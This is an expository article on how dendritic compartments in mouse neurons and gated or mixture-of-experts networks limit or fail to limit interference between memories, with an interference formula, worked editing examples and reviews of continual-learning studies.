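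In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in mice. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever when they heard a tone, for a water reward (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). The group filmed layer 2/3 neurons in the motor cortex using two sensors, one that lit up when glutamate reached a synapse and one that lit up when calcium rose in the receiving neuron. With both, the group could see when each synapse was active and when the neuron fired.

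A synapse on an apical dendrite tended to strengthen if it had been active at the same time as its close neighbours. On a basal dendrite, strengthening depended on whether the synapse had been active when the neuron fired. According to the abstract in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), stopping some neurons from firing reduced strengthening in the basal dendrites but did not affect apical plasticity.

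The first of these results is correlational and the second causal. In the basal dendrites, how a synapse changes depends on the output of the whole cell, to which every other branch contributes. Learning on one basal branch could therefore change which synapses strengthen on another. Apical synapses don't seem to depend on the cell's output in this way, which fits the slice recordings in which local spikes triggered plasticity without the cell body's involvement.

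O'Hare (2022) found a related difference between apical and basal dendrites after altering single neurons so that their internal stores released more calcium. This changed how closely the responses of the apical dendrites matched those of the cell body, but not how closely the responses of the basal dendrites did.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* suggests that designers of AI systems might use several learning rules within one unit. However, local learning rules alone would not confine the effects of a change. Wright and colleagues taught their mice only one task, so the experiment does not show whether a second task would have used other branches.

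### Memories that share branches

Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, compared two memories and found that dendritic branches linked them. Each mouse explored one box, A, for ten minutes and later explored another, B, with different sights, sounds and smells. Two days after that, it got a foot shock as soon as it returned to B. The experimenters then measured how much it froze in A, in B and in a box it had never seen.

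If the mouse had explored the two boxes five hours apart, it later froze in A as well, even though it had been shocked only in B. This didn't happen when the visits were two days or more apart. The group varied which boxes served as A and B, so the effect depended on the time between visits rather than a resemblance between particular boxes. If the shock is thought of as an edit to the mouse's knowledge of B, the fear of A is a side effect. That fear may be sensible for a wild animal, since two places visited on the same day could easily share a predator.

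In the retrosplenial cortex, which helps animals remember places, more of the same neurons were active in boxes explored five hours apart than in boxes explored a week apart. This overlap was enough to link memories. Sehgal and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse explored one box, switched them on with light the next day, and let the mouse explore a second box the day after that. The two memories became linked despite the two-day gap. Switching on a random group of neurons did not link them.

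To test whether dendrites make their own contribution, the group filmed the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in six mice. The same stretches of dendrite were active in both boxes more often when the visits were five hours apart than when they were seven days apart. New spines followed a similar pattern. The table compares mice that explored new boxes with mice that stayed in their home cage between imaging sessions. The correlation is between the number of new spines a stretch of dendrite gained on the first occasion and the number it gained on the second. The last column gives the share of later spines that grew within 5 micrometres of an earlier new one.

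| Mice | Interval | Correlation in new spines per stretch | Later spines close to earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored two new boxes | 5 hours | 0.37 | 43.3% |
| Explored two new boxes | 7 days | 0.09 | 19.6% |
| Stayed in home cage | 5 hours | 0.14 | 32.4% |
| Stayed in home cage | 7 days | 0.22 | 32.0% |

Only the correlation of 0.37 was statistically reliable. In the home-cage mice, which had no new box to remember, about a third of later spines also grew close to earlier ones. The excess attributable to linked memories is therefore closer to 11 percentage points than to 43.

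All of this evidence is correlational, and Sehgal and colleagues say they could not conclusively rule out from their imaging that whole neurons became active again, along with all their dendrites. But when they grouped stretches of dendrite whose activity was highly correlated, they found an average of only 1.15 stretches per group, so few of the stretches they could see were active together.

The researchers also ran a causal test using channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets ions into a cell when light strikes it. They attached a genetic tag that directs the protein to recently active stretches of dendrite. Light made neurons fire when the protein was untagged, but caused only small voltage changes at the cell body when it was tagged. The researchers labelled dendrites while mice explored A, stimulated those dendrites a day later, and let the mice explore B a day after that. After the shock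 in B, these mice froze more in A than in an unfamiliar box, while control mice froze about equally in the two. Each group had ten mice.

Stimulating dendrites that the group had labelled during an earlier fear lesson did not make mice freeze, but stimulating the whole neurons did. The dendritic stimulation therefore probably worked by influencing where the memory of B was stored, rather than by making the mouse recall A. Because the light hit all the labelled stretches of dendrite at once, the experiment can't show that any single branch held both memories.

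No one forced two memories formed five hours apart onto different branches in a live mouse to see whether they would stay unlinked. Sehgal and colleagues did this in a simulated network, where using separate branches reduced the overlap between the neurons involved in the two memories to the level for memories formed several days apart. Removing local changes in excitability and plasticity from the model also abolished the linking.

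In the simulation, two memories mixed more when the neurons had dendritic mechanisms than when they lacked them, so adding compartments does not necessarily prevent side effects. Plasticity on a branch makes nearby plasticity more likely, so a second memory formed soon after the first tends to be stored in the same place. If its inputs had reached other branches, the same mechanism would have kept the two memories apart. Whether memories mix therefore depends on which inputs go to which branches. In the brain, this allocation seems to be determined partly by timing, partly by inhibition and partly by the route through which an input arrives, none of which reliably indicates which memories should stay separate.

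Two memories can share neurons and still differ. The overlap between linked boxes came disproportionately from the most active neurons. When Sehgal and colleagues excluded the top 10% from the analysis, the activity patterns for A and B became easier to distinguish. A mouse can therefore plausibly tell the boxes apart and still fear both.

### New learning among old synapses

Even when a memory has a branch largely to itself, later learning may act on the same branch. Li and colleagues followed spines on layer 5 neurons in the frontal association cortex while mice learned to fear a tone, and then while some of the mice underwent extinction. In extinction, the tone is played repeatedly without a shock, which normally reduces the fear. Some spines' responses to the tone had grown in the days after fear learning. These spines responded less after extinction, and a spine's response was no longer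 linked to its synchrony with others. In earlier work on the same cortical area, extinction made new spines grow very close to where fear learning had removed them.

For a single tone, this is desirable, because the new lesson corrects the old one. But the effects also reached spines that had not been active. Li and colleagues inferred from a statistical model of their observations that a spine active during fear learning was more likely to survive, while its neighbours were more likely to disappear after the memory had settled. They call this a causal inference model, though it relies on observed spines, not on an experiment that switched particular spines on or off. Kastellakis and colleagues mention a more direct test in hippocampal neurons, in which strengthening more than five neighbouring synapses at once weakened the inactive synapses among them.

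In slices, by contrast, Magó and colleagues often saw inactive neighbouring synapses grow stronger. Whether neighbours strengthen or weaken probably depends on how many synapses change and how close together they are, but either change could cause interference.

### Behaviour that nobody tested

These experiments measured only a few behaviours. Sehgal and colleagues measured freezing in three boxes, Godenzini and colleagues measured it during two tones, and Wright and colleagues followed one lever press. Cichon and Gan came closest to testing for side effects by checking whether a newly learned skill survived, but they also studied only a handful of movements. None of the studies compared an animal's whole repertoire before and after learning, so they would not have detected whether a mouse that kept its forward running had become worse at finding food or recognising a cage-mate.

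It is hard to see how anyone could run such a comparison, since there is no list of everything a mouse knows. An artificial network also has many behaviours, but we can inspect all its parameters and work out mathematically when changing some of them cannot affect a given output.

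## Mathematical analysis: when an update to one part leaves the rest unchanged

A small model is enough to show when a change to one part of a network can affect the output on another input. It has several compartments, each with its own weights and its own gate:

f(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) wₖ·φₖ(x)

Here x is an input, such as a question, and f(x) is the network's output, a single number. The index k runs over the compartments. The features φₖ(x) are a list of numbers that represent x in compartment k, and the weights wₖ are a list of the same length. The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The gate gₖ(x) is 0 if compartment k takes no part in processing x and 1 if it takes part fully. Training changes only the weights, so a given input always has the same gates and features.

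### The interference formula

Suppose the output on x should have been y. The error is e = f(x) − y, and the squared-error loss is e²/2, where the half only tidies the algebra. The gradient of this loss for the weights of compartment k is e gₖ(x) φₖ(x). One training step with learning rate η, a small number that sets the size of the step, therefore changes those weights by:

Δwₖ = −η e gₖ(x) φₖ(x)

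A compartment whose gate is closed doesn't change at all. On any other input x′, each compartment contributes gₖ(x′) Δwₖ·φₖ(x′) to the change in output, so the total is:

Δf(x′) = −η e Σₖ gₖ(x) gₖ(x′) φₖ(x)·φₖ(x′)

In this interference formula, the term for each compartment is large only if the compartment is open for both inputs and their features there are similar. Positive and negative terms can also cancel, but a designer can't rely on that for every input.

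A more general version holds approximately for any network trained by gradient descent. *Distal Interference* (van Deventer and Bosman, 2024) shows that a small step on x changes the output on x′ by −η, times the rate at which the loss changes with the output on x, times the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs. Each gradient lists how an output would respond to a small change in each parameter. In the gated model, the entries for compartment k are gₖ(x) φₖ(x), and the approximation is exact because the output is linear in the weights.

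Whether the learning rule is local makes little difference here. A local rule might replace −ηe with a signal available in each compartment, such as the calcium level on a branch. Each term would then have its own multiplier, but the gates and features would still determine which other inputs the change affects.

### A case with two compartments

For example, suppose Anna Berg now works at Calder Hospital and Jonas Holm still works at Norvik Shipping. The output is the model's score for "Calder Hospital" as the answer. The developer trains the model on the question of where Berg works. The score is 0.2 and should be 1, so e = −0.8. With a learning rate η of 0.5, the factor −ηe is 0.4.

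In compartment 1, the features are (1, 0) for the Berg question and (0.6, 0.8) for the same question about Holm, so their dot product is 0.6. In compartment 2, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. The table shows the effect of one step for different gates, starting from the same error each time.

| Gates for Berg (compartments 1, 2) | Gates for Holm (compartments 1, 2) | Change in Berg's score | Change in Holm's score |
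|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

When both questions open only compartment 1, Holm's score rises by 0.6 for every 1 that Berg's rises. If the developer trains until Berg's score reaches 1, Holm's rises by 0.48. A lower learning rate would make the side effect of each step smaller, but the developer would need more steps, so the total would still be 0.48.

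### Four conditions for low interference

The formula gives two conditions. The first is low gate overlap, which means that few compartments are open for both inputs. The second is low feature overlap within a compartment, which means that the two inputs' features have a dot product close to zero in any compartment they both open. Each compartment needs to meet only one of these conditions, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. In the last two rows of the table, Holm's score stays the same in one row because the questions open different compartments, and in the other because they share a compartment but none of its features.

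The same substitution works in deeper networks. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) treats each unit that outputs zero for negative sums as a gate that is open when the sum is positive. A path from input to output is active if every gate along it is open. The paper proves that, for very wide networks with fixed gates and random starting weights, the quantity that governs interference between two inputs is proportional to their similarity multiplied by the number of paths active for both. There is therefore no interference if the inputs have zero similarity or share no active paths.

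In practice, closed gates are the safer of the two. Van Deventer and Bosman point out that rounding errors, and training algorithms that modify the gradient before applying it, can make a dot product nonzero when it should be exactly zero. This is less likely when the two inputs use entirely separate weights.

The formula also assumes that the gates stay fixed, which even complete separation between compartments does not guarantee. Suppose compartment 2 alone answers the Holm question, with a score of 0.9, while compartment 1 would give 0.2. If later training shifts Holm's gates from (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.7), the score drops to 0.69, although neither compartment's weights have changed.

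In a mixture-of-experts model, freezing the router doesn't guarantee that an update to one part leaves the rest unchanged. *GRIP* (2026) explains that expert choice also depends on the router's input vectors, which change when training alters experts in earlier layers. If the router isn't frozen, its weights can change too, and *SAME* (2026) attributes some forgetting to this drift alone.

In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's image-recognition experiments, networks with frozen gates generalised poorly when the gates were taken from early in training, but did as well as an ordinary network when they were taken from late in training. Much of what a network learns may be which parts to use for which input.

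The fourth condition, protected shared parameters, concerns the components that compute the features and gates. If training changes a component that supplies features to every compartment, φₖ(x′) changes even for inputs unrelated to the edit. A developer can freeze such components or allow only changes that preserve the features of other inputs.

The table sets out what each condition would mean in a neuron and in an MoE transformer.

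| Condition | In a neuron | In an MoE transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Low gate overlap | Two experiences activate different branches | The router sends the tokens of two texts to different experts |
| Low feature overlap within a compartment | Two experiences use different synapses on the same branch | The vectors of two tokens have little in common inside the same expert |
| Stable gates | An old input activates the same branches after new learning | Old tokens go to the same experts, with neither router drift nor routing shift |
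| Protected shared parameters | The cell body and the neurons that supply its inputs respond as before | Attention and the other components that process every token stay the same |

The comparison is weakest for feature overlap. In the formula, a weight changes only if its own input was active, but Magó and colleagues found that inactive synapses could strengthen in the slices they studied. Gates in neurons also may not be very stable, since Sehgal and colleagues' work on linked memories suggests that learning itself shifts them.

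The formula holds only approximately for experts, because each expert is a small network with a nonlinear function inside. For small changes, the general version applies, with the gradients inside each expert replacing the features.

### An example with 128 experts

Consider an MoE layer with 128 experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token. Suppose, unrealistically, that it picks every set of 8 with equal probability and independently for each token. Each of the 8 experts that process one token then has an 8 in 128 chance of also processing another, so two tokens share 8 × 8/128 = 0.5 experts on average. The probability that they share none is:

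(120/128) × (119/127) × … × (113/121) ≈ 0.59

Two tokens are less well separated across a whole transformer than within one such layer. Across 48 of these layers, they share 24 experts on average, and the chance that they share none is about 1 in 120 billion.

Each expert processes 8 in 128 tokens, or one in 16, so the probability that a 100-token text never uses a given expert is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0016. If a developer changes only that expert, texts that never use it are the only ones certain to produce exactly the same output. The change could therefore affect almost every text of this length, though the effect may be tiny. Training on such a text would also change nearly all the experts in the layer.

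Real routers use some experts more than others and tend to send neighbouring tokens to the same ones. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, measured expert choice to explain the speed of speculative decoding, a text-generation technique. In Qwen3-30B, an open model with 128 experts per layer and 8 per token, neighbouring tokens shared 43.1% of their experts, or about 3.4 of the 8. Uniform routing would give 6.3%, and accounting for the unequal use of experts would raise this only to 11.9%. The larger Qwen3-235B had an overlap of 44.7%. Four tokens in a row used 19.5 different experts per layer in Qwen3-30B, compared with 29.1 under uniform routing.

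The overlap falls with the distance between tokens. Across eight models, it averaged 35.1% for neighbouring tokens and 26.4% for tokens three positions apart, which is still 2.5 times what independent routing would produce. A real text of 100 tokens therefore probably uses fewer experts than in the uniform example and is more likely to miss any particular one.

Side effects depend on overlap between different texts, which Ranjan and colleagues did not measure. Reports on what routers respond to are less encouraging on this point. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes an early open MoE model, reports that words such as "self" in Python code often go to the same expert, and that indentation always does. Of the kinds of text compared, only mathematics had even a slightly different distribution of experts. A router of this kind might well send the words "works at" to the same experts in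 a sentence about Berg as in one about Holm, and perhaps in one about an unrelated person.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) finds that experts occupy overlapping regions of the space of token vectors, but that routing is still selective. In all 18 comparisons, the experts that the router chose fitted a token better than an alternative set with a similar load. The alternative set's error was a median of 1.28 times as large. This selectivity is good for prediction but doesn't guarantee low gate overlap.

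The formula leaves out attention, which can carry the effect of an edit to later tokens. Suppose a developer changes an expert in layer 10 that, in a certain text, processes only the token "Berg". The expert's new output changes the residual stream at that position. Attention in layer 11 can then use the altered vector to update the later token "Holm", even though "Holm" never passed through the edited expert. The router in layer 11 may then choose different experts for "Holm", which is a routing shift. Only tokens before "Berg" are sure to be unaffected, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

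Attention also affects which tokens a router can separate. In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that attention merges many features, such as subject matter and position in the text, into the one vector that the router receives. Tokens with different combinations of features then end up on the same route, and they derive a lower bound on the forgetting this mixing can cause.

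### What isolation costs

It might seem best to push overlap to zero, but French's link between forgetting and generalisation appears in this model too. Suppose the output on x′ has an error e′ of its own. For a small step, the loss on x′ changes by:

e′ Δf(x′) = −η e e′ Σₖ gₖ(x) gₖ(x′) φₖ(x)·φₖ(x′)

If the sum is positive and both errors have the same sign, training on x also improves the answer to x′, which is called transfer. If the errors have opposite signs, or if the answer to x′ was already correct, the same overlap makes that answer worse. An edit should transfer to some questions and leave others unchanged. "Who employs Anna Berg?" should overlap with the training question, because otherwise the model would still answer "Norvik Shipping" to the new wording. "Where does Jonas Holm work?" shouldn't overlap with it, although the two are worded more alike. A general setting of the gates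 can achieve this only if the gates respond to the person rather than to the wording.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, calculated the trade-off for a linear network that learns two tasks in turn. Let a be the similarity of the two tasks' input features and b the similarity of the outputs they require, each between 0 and 1. Transfer T is how much learning the first task reduces the error on the second, and retention R is how well the network still does the first task at the end. On both scales, an untrained network scores 0 and a perfect one 1. When the inputs have far more dimensions than the hidden factors that generate them:

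T = a(2b − a)

R = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

If two tasks have the same inputs but need unrelated outputs (a = 1, b = 0), transfer and retention are both −1, so the network does worse than if it had learned nothing. If the inputs are unrelated and the outputs are the same, transfer is 0 and retention is 1. Berg and Holm are closer to the first case, since similar questions need different answers.

Hiratani then gave each task a random gate that lets through only a fraction p of the inputs, which replaces a with pa in both equations. With p = 0.25, retention in the bad case rises from −1 to 0.93. But transfer between two identical tasks, which was perfect without gates, falls to 0.44. Averaged over all levels of similarity, transfer is best at p = 0.75, while retention keeps improving as p falls.

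The trade-off between transfer and retention is less severe if the gates adapt to the task. In Hiratani's adaptive version, the network first tries the old gates on the new task and is more likely to keep them if the error is small. This improved average transfer with a fairly small loss of retention. Such a network needs a trial to determine whether two tasks should share gates, whereas someone editing a network usually knows which answer should change but has no complete list of the ones that shouldn't.

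Hiratani also tested parameter locality almost directly, by keeping all the inputs active but letting only some of the weights change. Neither transfer nor retention depended on what fraction could change. The two-compartment case helps explain this. If a developer freezes a random half of the weights, each training step achieves about half the intended change and has about half the side effect. Training then takes more steps and ends with the same side effect as before. This result applies when the network has many more weights than the task requires and the weights are frozen without regard to what they do. Under those conditions, it is a strong argument against treating a small number of changed parameters as evidence that an edit is safe.

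Penalising any change in the first task's outputs during training worked better in the same model. Retention was almost perfect and transfer didn't suffer, unless the two tasks used the same features. The penalty confined new learning to feature directions that the first task didn't use, much as null-space projection does in model editing. Tasks could therefore share compartments if their features overlapped little within each one. Hiratani tested the main predictions with a small nonlinear network on images of handwritten digits. As before, random gates improved retention but reduced transfer, and learning new outputs for familiar images gave the worst results.

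Two other analyses of gated networks also give reasons not to separate tasks completely. In *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (2022), raising the threshold at which gates open made a network process two tasks more separately. As the threshold increased, the error rate first fell and then rose, so an intermediate threshold was best. However, the network learned both tasks at the same time, and the theory doesn't cover learning them in sequence. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) found that training in such networks favours representations shared across tasks, and that these determine how well the network generalises and transfers. Keeping tasks apart may therefore work against the training process and lose some of its benefits.

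Isolation also divides a network's capacity. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in ten compartments of 100, and each task may use only one compartment. In the linear model, a compartment can fit at most 100 independent examples exactly, so a task with 150 wouldn't fit even if the other nine compartments were mostly unused. Anything that all the tasks need, such as grammar, would have to be learned separately in each compartment.

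### The price of a complete guarantee

Van Deventer and Bosman prove a lower bound on the size of a network in which training on one input never changes the output for distant inputs. Each input is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1, and two points are distant if any coordinate differs by more than a chosen amount δ. Training must also be able to change the output at every point. Under these conditions, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to zⁿ, where z is about 1/δ.

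The proof places a grid of points across the input space, all distant from one another. Each point must have a nonzero gradient, and no two gradients may overlap, so the gradients must all be at right angles to one another. A space can't contain more directions at right angles than it has dimensions, so the network needs at least one parameter for each grid point. With z = 20, the network needs about 400 parameters for inputs with two coordinates and about 10 trillion for inputs with ten, and a language model's inputs have thousands of coordinates.

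A lookup table, which divides the input space into small cells and stores a separate value for each, meets the requirement but has this drawback. Van Deventer and Bosman compared a table with 20 divisions per coordinate to ordinary networks on inputs with two coordinates. After one round of training on a single point, the table's output hadn't changed at any point more than 0.05 away in either coordinate. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, about 98% of the total change occurred at such points. These points make up at least 99% of the area, so the change had spread almost evenly across the input space.

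They then trained the models on 16 regions of the space in turn. Only the table remembered all of them, while the ordinary networks retained roughly the last two. But these networks could learn the regions in sequence when the researchers mixed in examples of the network's own earlier outputs. Such rehearsal doesn't isolate any part of the network from updates, but it may require fewer resources than isolation where someone can generate suitable examples.

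The theorem rules out a network of practical size that can learn anything anywhere and still guarantee, from its structure alone, that no distant output will change. Useful edits may still be possible, because real sentences occupy a minute part of the space of possible inputs and an editor can usually tolerate very small changes. A space also has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular than exactly perpendicular.

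### What has been proved about mixtures of experts

Separation can sometimes help a network to learn in the first place. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) studied data in several clusters. Each cluster has its own function to learn, and all the clusters share a common function, whose sign and strength vary so that its contributions add up to zero. In a single network, the gradients for the common function largely cancel. For one such set-up, Kawata and colleagues prove that a single network of reasonable size never learns the common function.

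A mixture of experts can learn both functions. Small random differences at the start make each expert slightly better at one cluster, and the router learns to send that cluster's data to that expert, which then learns both functions without the opposing gradients. So separating tasks doesn't always lose what they have in common. The proof relies on a schedule that trains the experts and router in separate phases and resets the experts partway through. The clusters are also mixed together during training, so the result is about interference during ordinary training and doesn't show that a network keeps an old task when it learns a new one.

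*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant theory of forgetting. In each round, one of N linear tasks arrives at random, with a distinctive signal hidden in its data. The router sends the whole dataset to a single expert, which makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the new data exactly. The other experts stay the same. The router's training loss favours sending similar tasks to the same expert and spreading the load across experts.

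When experts outnumber tasks by enough, each expert provably settles on one task after an initial period of exploration. From then on, new tasks cause no further forgetting. Average forgetting falls towards zero as training continues, but partly because the average covers all past rounds, so mistakes made during exploration count for less and less even though nothing has corrected them.

The proof also depends on freezing the router. If the router keeps learning, the differences between its scores for different experts eventually shrink, and it starts sending tasks to the wrong ones. In a simulation with six tasks, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning and swung widely when it kept learning. The need to freeze the router is the condition of stable gates again, derived here from the behaviour of a learning router. Adding more experts than needed only prolonged the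 exploration.

When there are more tasks than experts, similar tasks share an expert and some error remains. Adding more experts doesn't remove this error, because the router can't distinguish between similar tasks. This case is the important one for edits, since Berg's employer and Holm's employer would be very similar tasks. Li and colleagues also suggest that using several experts per task might reduce forgetting but could split up tasks that would have helped each other. Their experiments with image data gave similar results, but the theory assumes a single MoE layer, one expert per task and no attention, so we can infer little from it about a transformer in which each token takes its own path through dozens of layers.

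Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, include attention in their model. They define a task as a relation, such as which country a city is in, with sentence patterns that express it and a table of facts. They prove that a transformer with one mixture-of-experts layer can give every task its own expert, whose size depends only on the number and length of that task's patterns and the size of its table. One attention head picks out the subject and another picks out the sentence pattern, and the router uses only the pattern to choose an expert.

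The proof constructs suitable weights by hand and doesn't show that training would find them. When the group trained one-layer models on 50 relations from a public database, with 200 facts for each, ordinary training scattered the tasks across experts. Adding a load-balancing term to the loss didn't change this. Tasks and experts corresponded clearly only when a further term used task labels to train the router to pick a specified expert for each task. Accuracy was about the same.

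Even in the ideal version, the router would send both "Anna Berg works at" and "Jonas Holm works at" to the expert for employers, because they follow the same pattern. Whether an edit to one left the other unchanged would then depend on how little the two names' features overlapped inside that expert.

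## Simulations and benchmarks of networks with gated dendrites

In a simulation, researchers can choose which branches can learn, which no one has managed for two competing memories in a live mouse. Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues built such a simulation in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, August 2026). In their model, inhibitory neurons allow plasticity in some branches and protect others from it, a role that Cichon and Gan's experiment suggested for somatostatin interneurons.

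### Simulated memories on separate branches

The model stores each memory as an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. Every excitatory neuron has a cell body that fires spikes and several dendritic branches that respond nonlinearly. In a thread about the preprint, Miehl (2025) explains that the balance of excitation and inhibition on a branch determines whether its synapses strengthen or weaken, and by how much. Each group of inhibitory neurons represents a different context and controls particular branches. Switching to a context frees some branches from inhibition, and a stimulus that arrives then forms an assembly through the synapses on those branches.

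A neuron can therefore belong to two assemblies through different branches. Point neurons in both assemblies would have only one set of connections with each other, so learning the second assembly could overwrite part of the first.

In a recurrent network of 400 neurons, the assemblies stayed stable. Part of a stimulus was enough to reactivate a whole assembly, according to *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary by SyNergy, a Munich research cluster to which one of the team belongs. The group then connected several simulated brain areas, projected assemblies from one area into another and associated assemblies across areas. Miehl reports that this did not cause what the network had already learned to decay.

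In the final test, visual and auditory areas fed into a third area that had to identify letters and numbers. Some images could not be distinguished by vision alone, as an O and a zero might not be. The third area distinguished them using assemblies specific to each context. It also gave the right answer when part of the sensory input was missing.

In a network with fairly realistic parts, separate plasticity can protect memories if something sends each memory to the right branch. The model doesn't include a mechanism for learning this routing. Miehl explicitly assumes that inhibitory neurons carry context signals, and the modellers decided which context was on. In Sehgal and colleagues' mice, two memories formed a few hours apart tended to use the same stretches of dendrite, and the simulation doesn't show how a brain would avoid this when it needed to.

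Controlling where a network learns is also different from controlling which branches affect its output. The interference formula used a single gate for both. With a plasticity gate p and an activity gate g, the term for compartment k becomes:

pₖ(x) gₖ(x′) φₖ(x)·φₖ(x′)

If training on x can change only one branch, but that branch helps to process every input, the change can still alter any output.

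Wilmes, Sprekeler and Schreiber (2016), in *Inhibition as a Binary Switch for Excitatory Plasticity in Pyramidal Neurons*, studied how a neuron might control plasticity and activity separately. In their detailed simulations, inhibition on a dendrite could block back-propagating action potentials and calcium spikes in an all-or-none manner, which would switch plasticity on or off. They also investigated whether inhibition could do this while ordinary synaptic signals still reached the cell body. If so, a branch could keep contributing an old memory while its synapses stayed fixed. But this would protect only the old branch, and the neuron would also need an activity gate to keep a newly changed branch from affecting responses to old inputs.

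*Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* describes a spiking network that tolerated synaptic changes better in the dendrites than near the cell body, but only when the dendrites and cell body were weakly coupled. Stability in that work means that the network's activity stays under control, which is a weaker requirement than keeping a memory intact.

### The active dendrites unit

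Networks built for machine learning use much simpler gates. Iyer and colleagues replaced the point neuron with a unit that has two kinds of input. The ordinary input x, such as an image, goes through a weighted sum as usual. A second input, the context vector c, is a list of numbers that represents the current task. Several dendritic segments receive it, each with its own weights uⱼ, and the unit uses whichever segment responds most strongly, whether positively or negatively:

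d = uⱼ·c, for the segment j with the largest |uⱼ·c|

y = (w·x + b) × σ(d)

The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) lies between 0 and 1, so it acts as a gate on the unit's output. The layer then keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. In the digit experiments below, it kept 5%, or about 102 of 2,048 units.

The gate also controls learning. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with y. If the unit is among those the layer keeps, the gradients are:

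for w: δ σ(d) x

for uⱼ: δ (w·x + b) σ(d) (1 − σ(d)) c

Both are zero for a unit that the layer discards, and the gradient is also zero for every segment that the unit didn't use. The first gradient contains σ(d) as a factor. At d = 4 the gate is 0.98 and at d = −4 it is 0.018, so the same error changes the feed-forward weights w about 55 times less in the second case. If the gates stay fixed, a training step on x changes the unit's output for another input x′, whose gate is σ(d′), by:

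Δy′ = −η δ σ(d) σ(d′) (x·x′ + 1)

The 1 comes from the constant b. This is the interference formula again, with one unit as the compartment.

Iyer and colleagues train the whole network by backpropagation, so the learning rule isn't local, even though each example changes only a small part of the network. Unlike the branches in Onasch and colleagues' model, which have plastic synapses that store part of a memory, the segments here store only information about when their unit should take part. All segments of a unit share the same feed-forward weights w, so two tasks that open the same unit will both change w.

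After training on a fixed set of tasks, the network can run without its dendritic segments. Each unit's gate takes one value per task, so the segments have in effect learned a list of which units to use for which task. Replacing the dendritic weights with a table of these gate values leaves every output unchanged and, for 100 tasks, reduces the network from 324 million parameters to 3.4 million.

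An experiment with a simulated robot arm suggests that having a gate matters more than having many segments. The arm learned ten tasks at the same time, such as opening a drawer and pushing an object. The context vector had ten entries, with a 1 for the current task and zeros elsewhere. The network with dendrites succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network that had about 7% more parameters and received the same task label as part of its normal input. The label alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the dendritic network was also sparser, which may have contributed.

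With one segment per unit instead of ten, the success rate was still 85.6%, and with twenty it was 89%. The small differences make sense, because multiplying u by a one-hot vector picks out one entry of u, so a single segment can hold a separate gate for every task.

### Accuracy on shuffled digits

Permuted MNIST is the standard test of forgetting in this literature. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of all its images in its own fixed random order, and the network must still identify the digit. The network trains on one task at a time, never returns to earlier ones, and uses the same ten outputs throughout, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

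For each task, Iyer and colleagues used the average of its training images as the context vector. At test time the network received no task label, so it compared each image with the stored averages and used the closest one as the context. In a harder version, the network received no task labels during training either, and a statistical test determined whether each new batch of images came from a known task or a new one.

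| Network | Task labels in training | Accuracy after 10 tasks | Accuracy after 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active dendrites | Yes | 94.6% | 81.4% |
| Active dendrites | No | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Active dendrites with synaptic intelligence | Yes | 97.2% | 91.6% |

Synaptic intelligence is a separate method that slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Combining it with gated dendrites looks very effective, but some of the gain may come from longer training, because the combined network trained for 20 passes through each task's data, compared with three for the version in the first row.

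Iyer and colleagues also tested dendrites and sparsity separately. A network with only one of them did better than chance but clearly worse than a network with both. Letting more units stay active sharply lowered accuracy, while adding segments raised it only a little. With ten segments per unit instead of 100, accuracy on 100 tasks was 78.5%.

The importance of sparsity fits the formula. Two images that each activate a random 5% of 2,048 units share about five of their 102 active units, while two that each activate a random half share about 512 of 1,024. The benefit of the dendrites is harder to interpret, because the ordinary networks in these experiments received only the 784 pixels, so removing the dendrites also removed the context signal. The robot experiment avoided this confound.

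Shuffled pixels also make it unusually easy to recognise the task. Each random shuffle produces a very different average image, so an image usually resembles the average for its own task more than that of any other task. The averages for real tasks may be too similar to tell apart. For example, the average of many questions about where Anna Berg works would look much like the average of many questions about Jonas Holm.

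### Gates with and without task labels

The idea of giving each task its own sparse part of a network is older than active dendrites. In 2018, Nicolas Masse, Gregory Grant and David Freedman introduced context-dependent gating, which assigns a subset of neurons to each task in advance and silences the others. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes these subsets as partly overlapping. Context-dependent gating needs the correct task label during training and testing.

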